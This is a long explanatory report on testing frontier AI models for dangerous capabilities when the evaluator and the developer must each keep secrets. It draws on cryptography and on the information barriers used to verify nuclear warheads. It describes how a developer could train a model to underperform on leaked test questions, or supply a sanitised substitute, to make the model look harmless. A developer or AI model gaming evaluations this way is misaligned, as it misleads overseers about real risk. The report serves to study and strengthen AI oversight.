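# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities when evaluator and developer must both keep secrets

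## Two parties with secrets and one test between them

Dangerous capability tests measure whether an AI model could help someone cause mass harm, for example by guiding them towards a biological weapon or a damaging cyberattack. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models run such tests on their own systems, and government institutes and independent organisations now run them too. Testing is harder when the outside party (the evaluator) cannot show its questions to the company (the developer), and the developer will not hand over its model. Proposals for testing under these conditions borrow from cryptography, chip design and nuclear arms control. Arms control researchers have spent decades working on ways to identify a warhead without looking at it.

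The nuclear field supplies a real case, too. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of the country's warheads, was testing Anthropic's Claude models to see whether people could abuse them to develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was so sensitive. The agency may not reveal what it knows about building a bomb, and Anthropic's product loses much of its value if somebody else gets a copy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the version under test, was already public. Both sides have more at stake with an unreleased model, because the government wants its answer before the launch and the company has more to lose from a leak. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that one US government centre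 had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. An executive order of the following month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities.

### What the test asks, and why the questions stay secret

A dangerous capability test is an exam in which the evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and scores its replies against a key. The evaluator wants to measure the model's uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines as the advantage a determined user gets from the model beyond what the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available provide. The score is only a proxy for uplift, and some tests are better proxies than others. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which works from Meta's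 framework for catastrophic risks, describes tests of experimental design in biology and a private set that targets workflows leading directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate substitutes for them. Questions closer to the real weapon make the score more informative, but they are also harder to show to anyone.

A good result on such an exam does not prove a model safe. Current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Developers and institutes also vary widely in the details they publish about their results, a problem raised in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025).

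Evaluators keep their questions secret partly because a model trained on them may repeat answers it could not have worked out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which leaks inflated scores more when more material had leaked and when the model was larger. This can happen without bad faith, because a developer that serves its model over the internet receives every prompt in plain text, and logged prompts can end up in a later training set.

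In a test for dangerous capabilities, leaked questions can also lower the score. The developer would usually prefer its model to look harmless, and if it knew the questions, it could train the model to do badly on them without reducing the underlying ability. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, call the general practice of training on an auditor's prompts "teaching to the test".

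The content of a test can also be dangerous to reveal. A question that can distinguish an expert from an amateur may show the amateur which step matters, and the answer key reveals more. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Position* that a leaked question set in an area such as cybersecurity could have large consequences for national security. This report uses "hazard data" to mean questions, answers and grading keys that are classified or dangerous to release. If ordinary questions leak, the evaluator can write new ones at some expense, but nobody can take back a leaked fact about weapons.

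### What each side protects

The developer worries most about the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Using a 2024 estimate, Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. They also note that companies and governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a national security matter. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the nonprofit OpenMined, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark private.

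Architecture, meaning the kinds, number and size of a model's layers, matters commercially because a better design gives the same performance for less computing power. Developers can easily give away this trade secret by accident. An evaluator may ask for log-probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each next word was, to get a stable score without running every question many times. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who analyses those figures can also work out internal details such as the model's size. The inference code, the software that turns weights and a prompt into a reply, is also commercially sensitive because developers now get a good deal of performance from how a model samples and refines its answers.

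Developers also hold versions of their models that customers never see. They train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and an evaluator learns little from a refusal about what the model could have done. To find the limit of the model's capabilities, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse. According to NIST, developers frequently supply the US government with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A dishonest evaluator or a thief would want such a version, and Charnock and colleagues give the example of someone using it for help with a cyberattack.

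The evaluator must protect the questions and the answer key. It must also protect the model's replies, because a correct reply to a classified question may be as sensitive as the key. The grading method needs protection even when it contains nothing hazardous, because a developer who knows how the test is scored can tune the model to score well, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars to pass emissions tests.

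The choice of questions also reveals information, even if each question is harmless. A list of topics shows which steps a government thinks are hard and, by omission, what it may not have thought of. The nearest public example is the NNSA's later work with Anthropic. The agency gave the company a list of nuclear risk indicators, which Anthropic used to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from innocent ones. Anthropic stresses that the NNSA had developed the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared, which implies that the agency would not have shared a more revealing list.

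The two sides then checked the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. These were less realistic than real conversations, but they let the two organisations work together without the agency exposing classified material or the company exposing user data. The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, with no false alarms. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East.

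### Mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues describe this situation in set notation, where M is the model's developer and E is the evaluator. Each knows a body of information, $I_M$ or $I_E$, which includes a private set, $P_M$ or $P_E$, that it wants to keep from the other. The developer's privacy is intact as long as $P_M \cap I_E = \emptyset$, meaning that the evaluator knows nothing in the developer's private set. Each party also has a required set, the information it needs from the other for the test: $R_E$ is part of what the developer knows, and $R_M$ is part of what the evaluator knows.

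A privacy problem exists when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, when the evaluator requires something that the developer wants to keep private. It exists equally when $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$, where the developer requires something that the evaluator wants to keep private. If both hold at once, the parties have a mutual privacy problem. (The sentence in the paper that puts the first formula into words swaps the two parties. The formula is right.) Mutual privacy is the condition in which neither party learns what the other needs to keep secret. A test in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions is a double-blind test.

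Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, alongside facts and files. Otherwise, the developer would lose its privacy whenever $R_E$ overlapped with $P_M$, because the definition requires the evaluator to receive everything in $R_E$. An evaluator who asks for the weights, for example, may only need to be sure that the model under test is the one the public will get. For that, they suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which reveals nothing else about it. Designs for double-blind tests rely heavily on such substitutions, so their success depends largely on whether the substitute gives the evaluator enough information.

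The overlap is also lopsided. Evaluators clearly need things that developers hide, but developers may not need to read the questions, as Bucknall and colleagues concede. Developers need to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting what it learns, and watching the evaluator work is an easy way to find out. In practice, evaluators have had the weaker position, even though their secrets might seem easier to protect. This is because they usually test through the developer's own servers, under voluntary agreements that the developer can abandon.

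### Keeping the secret and believing the score

Any test design must keep each side's secrets from the other and produce a result that both believe. These demands conflict because each side's secrets include the evidence the other would use to check the score. Suppose an evaluator puts 100 classified questions to a model and reports that it got 60 right. The developer may suspect that the answer key contains mistakes, or that any search engine could have answered half the questions. The natural way to check is to read the questions, which the developer is not allowed to do. If the score were 5 instead, the evaluator might wonder whether it had tested the model about to go on sale or a less dangerous version, but it is not allowed to examine the model to find out.

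The conflict remains wherever the test runs. Running it on the developer's servers exposes the questions, and a promise not to log them is hard to verify. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back their fully private one. Running the test on the evaluator's servers exposes the model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues consider having a neutral third party hold both, but developers would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the third party. If the questions were classified, the third party would also need a security clearance.

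Trask and colleagues describe a problem with running the test on a shared machine that neither side controls. Before putting their secrets into such a machine, both parties would normally read the program to make sure that it sends nothing out. In an AI test, the developer brings inference code and the evaluator often brings grading code, and these are secret too, so each side is supposed to approve software that it isn't allowed to read.

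### The warhead inspector's version

Arms control has a similar problem. A treaty may require a state (the host) to dismantle warheads, and an inspector has to confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead and not a dummy. Measuring the object's radiation could confirm this, but Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that the measurements would also reveal the amounts and arrangement of plutonium and uranium inside, which all nuclear weapon states treat as highly sensitive. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on information barriers, which are equipment and procedures that take the secret measurement and display only an agreed unclassified result, typically pass or fail. The host has to trust that the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that the displayed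 result is correct. After reviewing some thirty years of this work, Kütt and Glaser concluded that no system had satisfied both at once.

Specialists use "certification" for the host's assurance that the equipment does not leak secrets, and "authentication" for the inspector's assurance that its results are true. The two conflict because an inspector may want to take the equipment apart after the measurement, when it has just handled the host's secrets.

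Three further terms come from cryptography and computer hardware. A commitment is a published fingerprint of some data, which fixes the data in advance without revealing it. For example, a developer can compute a short string, called a hash, from its model's weights before the test. The same file always gives the same hash, and an altered file gives a different one. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends such checks to stop anyone from substituting a sanitised model during the test. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed, but not that customers will use that file.

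A secure enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software running in the enclave. The attestation does not show how that software behaves, so somebody still has to know what the program does.

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea began in mathematics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a physical version that used neutrons to check whether two arrangements of metal cubes matched. A match revealed nothing about how the cubes were arranged. In an AI test, such a proof would be useful for showing that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model's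 weights.

### Should evaluators hide their tests at all?

Bucknall and colleagues answer two objections to this secrecy. One is that the public and the developer should both be able to scrutinize tests, because a test that nobody can examine may be a bad one. This worry has become more concrete since they wrote. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government has also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

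Bucknall and colleagues find the objection compelling and reply that openness comes in degrees. An accreditation body could vet the evaluators, and tests could be as open as their subject allows, with only the national security material kept private. Liu's own remedy is similar. Federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding, would act as third-party assessors. This line of reply seems right because evaluators can hide questions from a developer without hiding them from every qualified outsider, though the public would still have to trust the assessors.

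The other objection is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators if they knew what the evaluators were doing. Anthropic said in 2023, after an audit by the group now called METR, that it could have helped the auditors find more of the worrying behaviour if it had known more about the audit's design. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers can give most of that help without seeing the test, by providing more access and information. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues consider that an acceptable trade-off for independence.

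Giving the evaluator more information exposes more of the developer's secrets, which is the other half of the mutual privacy problem. But an evaluator who never rediscovers the trick that gets the best out of a model may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators have little time to find such tricks. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

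## How governments test frontier models with secret material today

Governments that test frontier models today rely mainly on contracts, security clearances and trust. None of these lets both sides keep all their secrets. Usually either the government gives its test questions to the developer or the developer gives its model to the government, and whichever side shares its secret carries most of the risk. Secure enclaves, the subject of a research agreement between NIST and OpenMined, could let both sides keep their secrets, but they have not moved much beyond pilots.

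### Questions sent to the developer

The cheapest method is to question the model through the developer's own interface, as a paying customer does. The evaluator sends questions over the internet and the model runs on the developer's servers, so the weights stay inside the company. To protect the questions, an evaluator can ask for zero data retention, a promise that the developer will not keep the prompts or replies once the model has answered.

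The evaluator has no good way to verify that promise, and the developer can break it by accident. Engineers keep records to trace faults, and companies run filters that detect possible misuse and save what they catch. A classified question about weapons is the kind of text these filters are built to catch. If somebody forgets to switch off the record-keeping or the filters for the evaluator's account, the developer breaks its promise, and the evaluator will probably never find out.

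This leaves nearly all the risk with the evaluator, which may be acceptable when the questions are merely unpublished. But an official who sends classified questions to a commercial server not approved for such material has already disclosed them, regardless of how the company handles them.

Even evaluators with nothing dangerous to hide have been reluctant to rely on these promises. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reserves its fully private set for a competition in which entrants' programs run without an internet connection. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so the foundation tests them on a semi-private set, because it can't be sure that nobody has kept a puzzle once it has passed through a company's interface. If it fully trusted the companies, it could compare all the systems on the same private puzzles. It also has to be cautious because a leak would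 spoil a contest with prize money.

### A copy of the model on government machines

Installing the model on government computers, or on a commercial cloud cleared for classified work, keeps the questions, replies and grading on the government's side. The risk then shifts to the developer, which has to trust the government's administrators and cyber defences with its most valuable file, the model weights.

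In the United States, NIST says that its testing centre's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across the government may take part. The National Nuclear Security Administration set a precedent when it tested Claude in 2024. Axios reported at the time that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

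The obvious danger is theft by a foreign state, but a government employee could also copy the model, perhaps in a version without its safeguards. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI partly addresses this. Its text in the Federal Register requires protections against insider risk, as well as rules on cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure, when the government has access to the most capable models.

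The evaluator still cannot be sure that its copy matches the model the developer will sell, since the developer may keep training its own copy during the test. The evaluator also depends on the developer for the software around the model. A badly set up model may give poor answers to questions it could have answered well, and the evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether the cause is the setup or a lack of ability.

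### People who cross the boundary

The two sides can send people instead of files. A cleared official can take questions to a secure room at the company, or a cleared engineer from the company can help run the test in a government building. A clearance makes it lawful to show someone a secret, and that person can be punished for passing it on, but they will still remember it. An engineer who has seen the questions returns to an employer that could use them to tune its model. An official who has seen how the model works may later take a job with a competitor. Each side therefore risks exposing its secrets through what the other's staff remember, in addition to any risk from the machine that runs the test.

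Developers have recently begun letting outside assessors work inside their companies for longer periods. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. The company likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

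The developer takes on more risk here because the assessors see far more of its secrets than a customer would. They are well placed to examine the company's safeguards or notice that it has tested the wrong version of a model. However, this arrangement is poorly suited to testing a model with classified questions, since the company can in principle see whatever the assessors type into its machines.

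Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out to list what can go wrong when outsiders get access. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. It sets six types of access, from simple questions to the model's internals and the computers it runs on, against seven categories of risk:

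- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The paper rates the severity of each combination, then proposes controls and assigns each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls include technical measures, contract terms and working procedures. They follow familiar computer security principles: giving people only the access their task needs, ending that access on a fixed date, and planning as if an intruder has already got in.

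Most of the seven risks threaten the developer. Hurel and colleagues also considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators. Their work is therefore more useful to an official with classified test questions for protecting the model than for protecting the questions.

All these forms of access require the developer's consent, but Congress may change that. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a developer that refused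 access might not be allowed to release its model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, also calls for independent examiners inside the companies. It points out that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee the work as it happens. But a factory inspector can usually tell the manufacturer what the inspection covers. An AI examiner with a legal right of entry would still need a way to keep classified questions from the company.

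### What the nuclear agency passed to Anthropic

The NNSA's work with Anthropic shows how a government can share useful information without handing over its questions. Anthropic learned what kinds of conversation worried the agency from the list of risk indicators behind its classifier, but it did not need the agency's reasons or the technical answers behind them. This can work only where experts can write a list that is both useful and fit to share. In some fields, any list good enough to build a classifier on might be too sensitive to share.

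The published detection rate of 94.8% on invented prompts means the classifier missed about one nuclear weapons query in twenty. The rate does not measure how much help Claude could have given with a bomb.

The absence of false alarms also needs some care, because the two sides used only hundreds of prompts. If a classifier has a true false-alarm rate of $p$, the chance that it raises none on $n$ independent harmless prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

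$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 150 of the prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. Even much lower rates matter once the classifier is deployed. If it screened 100,000 harmless conversations that touch on nuclear matters and ten dangerous ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean flagging 100 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones, so roughly nine flags in ten would be wrong.

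### The American testing centre and the June order

Most of the US government's dealings with developers have gone through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST in the Commerce Department. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 and cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release.

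CAISI also convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. NIST says evaluators regularly give feedback through it. The arrangement makes sense because a civilian measurement institute lacks most of the government's knowledge of weapons, while the agencies that have it are less practiced at testing AI models. A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI may therefore be opening its model to several agencies.

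Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds a route for testing models with strong hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring those abilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. According to the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

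Thirty days would be much longer than the few days some evaluators have had. But the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer can decline. It covers only cyber abilities, which leaves classified tests on nuclear or biological weapons to CAISI's agreements or to separate arrangements like the NNSA's. It also does not specify whose machines the test should run on, and that choice largely determines who bears the risk.

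The framework may settle that question, but the White House has not published it. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a White House official said in August that the administration had finished the framework on time and was discussing the next steps. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

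A lawsuit has revealed a few details of the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the documents it is withholding. The index lists the framework, a seven-page file dated 31 July, and 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest of these records dates from 25 June, so officials seem to have been clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

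Chris Fall, director of the centre that developers signed with, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence.

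These changes could affect developers' willingness to share models. A company may be willing to show an unreleased model to a technical unit because it expects engineers to handle the results, but it may be more careful if it expects those results to reach political staff quickly. Closer ties to the White House could also speed up the response to a dangerous finding, which is roughly the administration's argument for the move.

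### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has a longer public record. According to Hurel and colleagues, it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 in several areas that matter for security and published its findings in a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such a report can show how quickly a dangerous ability is growing across the industry without revealing the test questions, but readers learn less from it about any particular model.

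The institute depends on goodwill from American companies, which can leave it little time for testing. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less. It may now depend on the American government as well. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Reuters was relaying a Politico report based on a senior US official and another source. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before allies received the models.

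Security is a reason to follow that sequence if a new model can find weaknesses in software the government uses. But even if the institute and a developer have a contract on how to protect the questions and the weights, the sequence lets a third party delay the test until the British results come too late to affect the launch.

### The dispute over official secrecy

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Hsiao (2026) summarised the report in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, writing that, according to several people familiar with the matter, the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader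 and had stopped publishing its research.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to the White House (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). He accepted the need to protect critical systems but asked that the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that American businesses had learned from them about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose systems CAISI had publicly assessed. The example supports his case because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a report on them exposes no American company's weights or trade secrets. Such a report could still reveal how the government tests, but officials could leave out the sensitive questions.

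The order does not make clear what the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. It mentions both the threshold for covered models and the sharing of results with developers and researchers, and then gives "such a determination" to the director. Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share results, while Mingyan Liu, in her critique for the Federation of American Scientists, took it to mean that the director decides which models qualify. Under Budd's reading, the NSA could keep a developer from seeing its own model's results.

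On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. Its explanation of the lawsuit, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), says that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. This claim goes further than the text of the order, which forbids compulsory licensing. But a voluntary scheme can still put pressure on a company that wants the government's goodwill, and the reported request about British testers suggests that the White House is prepared to influence who sees a model and when.

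The government soon produced 132 pages, which Protect Democracy shared with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of substance redacted. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that secrecy invites corruption as well as mistakes that openness could have prevented.

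Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny, officials said that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". They also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of legal advice and of advice to the president. They withheld the emails about trusted partners partly on grounds of commercial secrecy, because they had drawn up the list of partners from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

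The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. Attackers could learn from a published cyber benchmark which weaknesses the government cares about, and a developer could learn from a published threshold how far to hold a model's score down. Customer lists are also legitimate commercial secrets. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret, including any that deal only with how a company applies or who hears a disagreement. The government says it could not reasonably separate any part for release, and nobody outside can check this without seeing the document. Officials and developers may both be content with the secrecy, and neither has much reason to press for openness, because the privacy that protects them from each other in a test also protects them from public scrutiny.

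Liu's critique proposes making the process more open while keeping the test questions secret. Besides the outside assessors described earlier, she wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that a company can tell whether it qualifies. The assessors would come from centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already work for the defence department. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when the government authorises commercial cloud services. She concedes in the Federation of American Scientists piece that another layer of review would take time and money, but thinks the burden would be manageable for centres already equipped for such work. Time may be the harder constraint, since the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before it goes to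 partners.

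## Information barriers that show warhead inspectors only pass or fail

A government can give a trusted outsider a security clearance before showing them classified test questions. But warhead inspectors work for a foreign state or an international agency, so no host will clear them to see its weapon designs. Weapons laboratories have therefore spent more than thirty years working on information barriers, which show inspectors only a pass or fail result. The laboratories have had some success in protecting the host's secrets, but much less in convincing inspectors that a pass is real.

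### Why inspectors need a measurement

Treaties between the United States and Russia have counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and attributed an agreed number of warheads to each. Yan and Glaser write in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that future treaties may limit the warheads themselves, including those in storage. Inspectors would then have to check that individual weapons are not dummies.

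The warhead usually sits in a closed container, but some of its radiation passes through the walls. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that measures those energies can help identify what is inside.

The host has legal as well as military reasons to keep these readings secret. Mayhew (2021) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear weapon states to help others acquire such weapons "directly or indirectly". Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) write in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* that the inspector should want a barrier too, because the treaty also binds states without nuclear weapons. They add that an honest host should want accurate equipment, since a false alarm would deny the host credit for dismantling a real warhead.

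### One measurement, from detector to light

The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), produced a detailed design for an information barrier system called AVNG. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how it was meant to work.

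The container goes into a shielded enclosure with two kinds of detector. One is a germanium crystal that separates gamma-ray energies finely enough to distinguish plutonium-239, the main ingredient of weapons-grade plutonium, from plutonium-240. The other counts neutrons that arrive in groups. Plutonium-240 nuclei split on their own and release about two neutrons at a time, so the pattern of these groups indicates how much plutonium-240 is present.

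Neither detector can weigh the plutonium alone. The gamma rays give the ratio $r$ of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, and the neutrons give the mass of plutonium-240, $m_{240}$. Ignoring small amounts of other isotopes, the total mass is

$$m \approx m_{240}\left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

If the neutron counter measured 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 were 0.06, the container would hold about 2.1 kilograms of plutonium. The host would want to keep all three numbers from the inspector.

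Another unit compares the results with agreed thresholds. It checks whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio is below 0.1 (which the parties took to mean weapons-grade), and whether the mass exceeds a minimum. The experts had not set that minimum in 2001, but Yan and Glaser give it as 2 kilograms for the version that Russian scientists later built. Each answer leaves through a one-way connection and appears as a green light for yes or a red light for no. The example above would turn all three lights green, and so would a container with twice as much of the same plutonium.

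The rest of the design protects the readings while they exist. Both detectors measure at the same time so that secret data spend less time in memory. The computers have no hard drives and keep classified data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. The software is on chips that nobody can rewrite in place, and the operator can do little more than press a button to choose a type of measurement. If someone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data.

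The inspector's main protection is a second, "open" mode. With an unclassified plutonium sample in the enclosure, the inspector can look at the full readings and check that the lights agree with them. *Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2000) explains that this mode is necessary because a barrier that always stays closed is difficult to authenticate. The watchdog connects to the measuring electronics only through the power supply, so the electronics receive no signal indicating which mode the system is in. This should make it harder for a host to build a machine that gives correct results for samples but false ones for warheads.

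### Attributes and templates

The AVNG checks that an inspected item has certain agreed properties, called attributes. Other barriers compare the item with a stored reference measurement, called a template. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) sets out what each method requires of the two sides.

To use attributes, the parties must agree on which properties to measure, what range of values to accept and how to combine the results into a verdict. They don't need to store any secret data between inspections, and the inspector can test the equipment with unclassified material. However, the agreed ranges must be wide enough to cover different weapon designs without revealing any of them. Kane and colleagues, who worked at or with Brookhaven National Laboratory, thought such wide ranges would let through objects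 that were not weapons. In principle, a host could cheat by presenting plutonium that met every criterion but had never been part of a warhead.

Measurement errors can force the parties to loosen the criteria further. Göttsche and Kirchner cite a test in which a gamma-ray method gave a mass of 290 grams for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239. The method gives only a minimum by design, because plutonium absorbs much of its own radiation. A treaty relying on the method would have to set its threshold below 290 grams for that ball to pass, and a much smaller piece of plutonium could then pass too. The AVNG's neutron method is less prone to this problem, though the container can still affect its result.

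With a template, the parties don't have to negotiate over weapon properties. They record the radiation from a reference warhead and agree only on how closely later items must match it. They can require a close match because the secret values stay behind the barrier and each weapon type has its own template. The comparison can even use the dimensions of internal components, which no state would write into a list of attributes. For these reasons, specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes, according to Yan and Glaser. They add that templates suit a regime with many items of the same type, while attributes suit a mixture of types.

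The drawback of using a template is that somebody must keep it. It contains secret information, so the host wants to guard it, but the inspector has to be sure that the host has not altered or replaced it. A host could also cheat at the start by supplying a dummy as the reference item, and every identical dummy would then match. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. Kane and colleagues suggest measuring warheads at deployment sites or as they come off deployment, because they presume that at least some weapons there are real. That presumption is reasonable for missiles on alert but less helpful for weapons that have spent years in storage.

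### Sandia's template system

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built the best-known template system. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes the device, known as TRIS. It uses a sodium iodide crystal, which is cheaper and hardier than germanium but blurs nearby gamma-ray energies together. The blurring matters little because the software keeps only the number of gamma rays in each of a few broad energy groups. According to Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, TRIS identifies an item by just 16 numbers, although Sandia's 2001 paper has 17.

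To make a template, the operators first measure the background radiation and calibrate the detector with slightly radioactive welding rods fixed inside it. They then measure the reference item, and the software subtracts the background from each group. When they inspect another item, the software compares its numbers with the stored ones by a statistic called reduced chi-square. In its standard form this is

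$$\chi_r^2 = \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_i \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

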